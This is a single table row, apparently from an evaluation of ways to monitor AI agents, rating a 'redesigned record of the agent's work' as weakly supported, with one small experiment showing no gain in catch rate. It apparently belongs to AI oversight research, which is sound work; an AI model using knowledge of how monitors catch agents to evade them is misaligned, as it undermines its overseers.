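| **Redesigned record of the agent's work** | Evidence that is hard to find | Weak | Yes, in one small experiment, with no gain in the catch rate |
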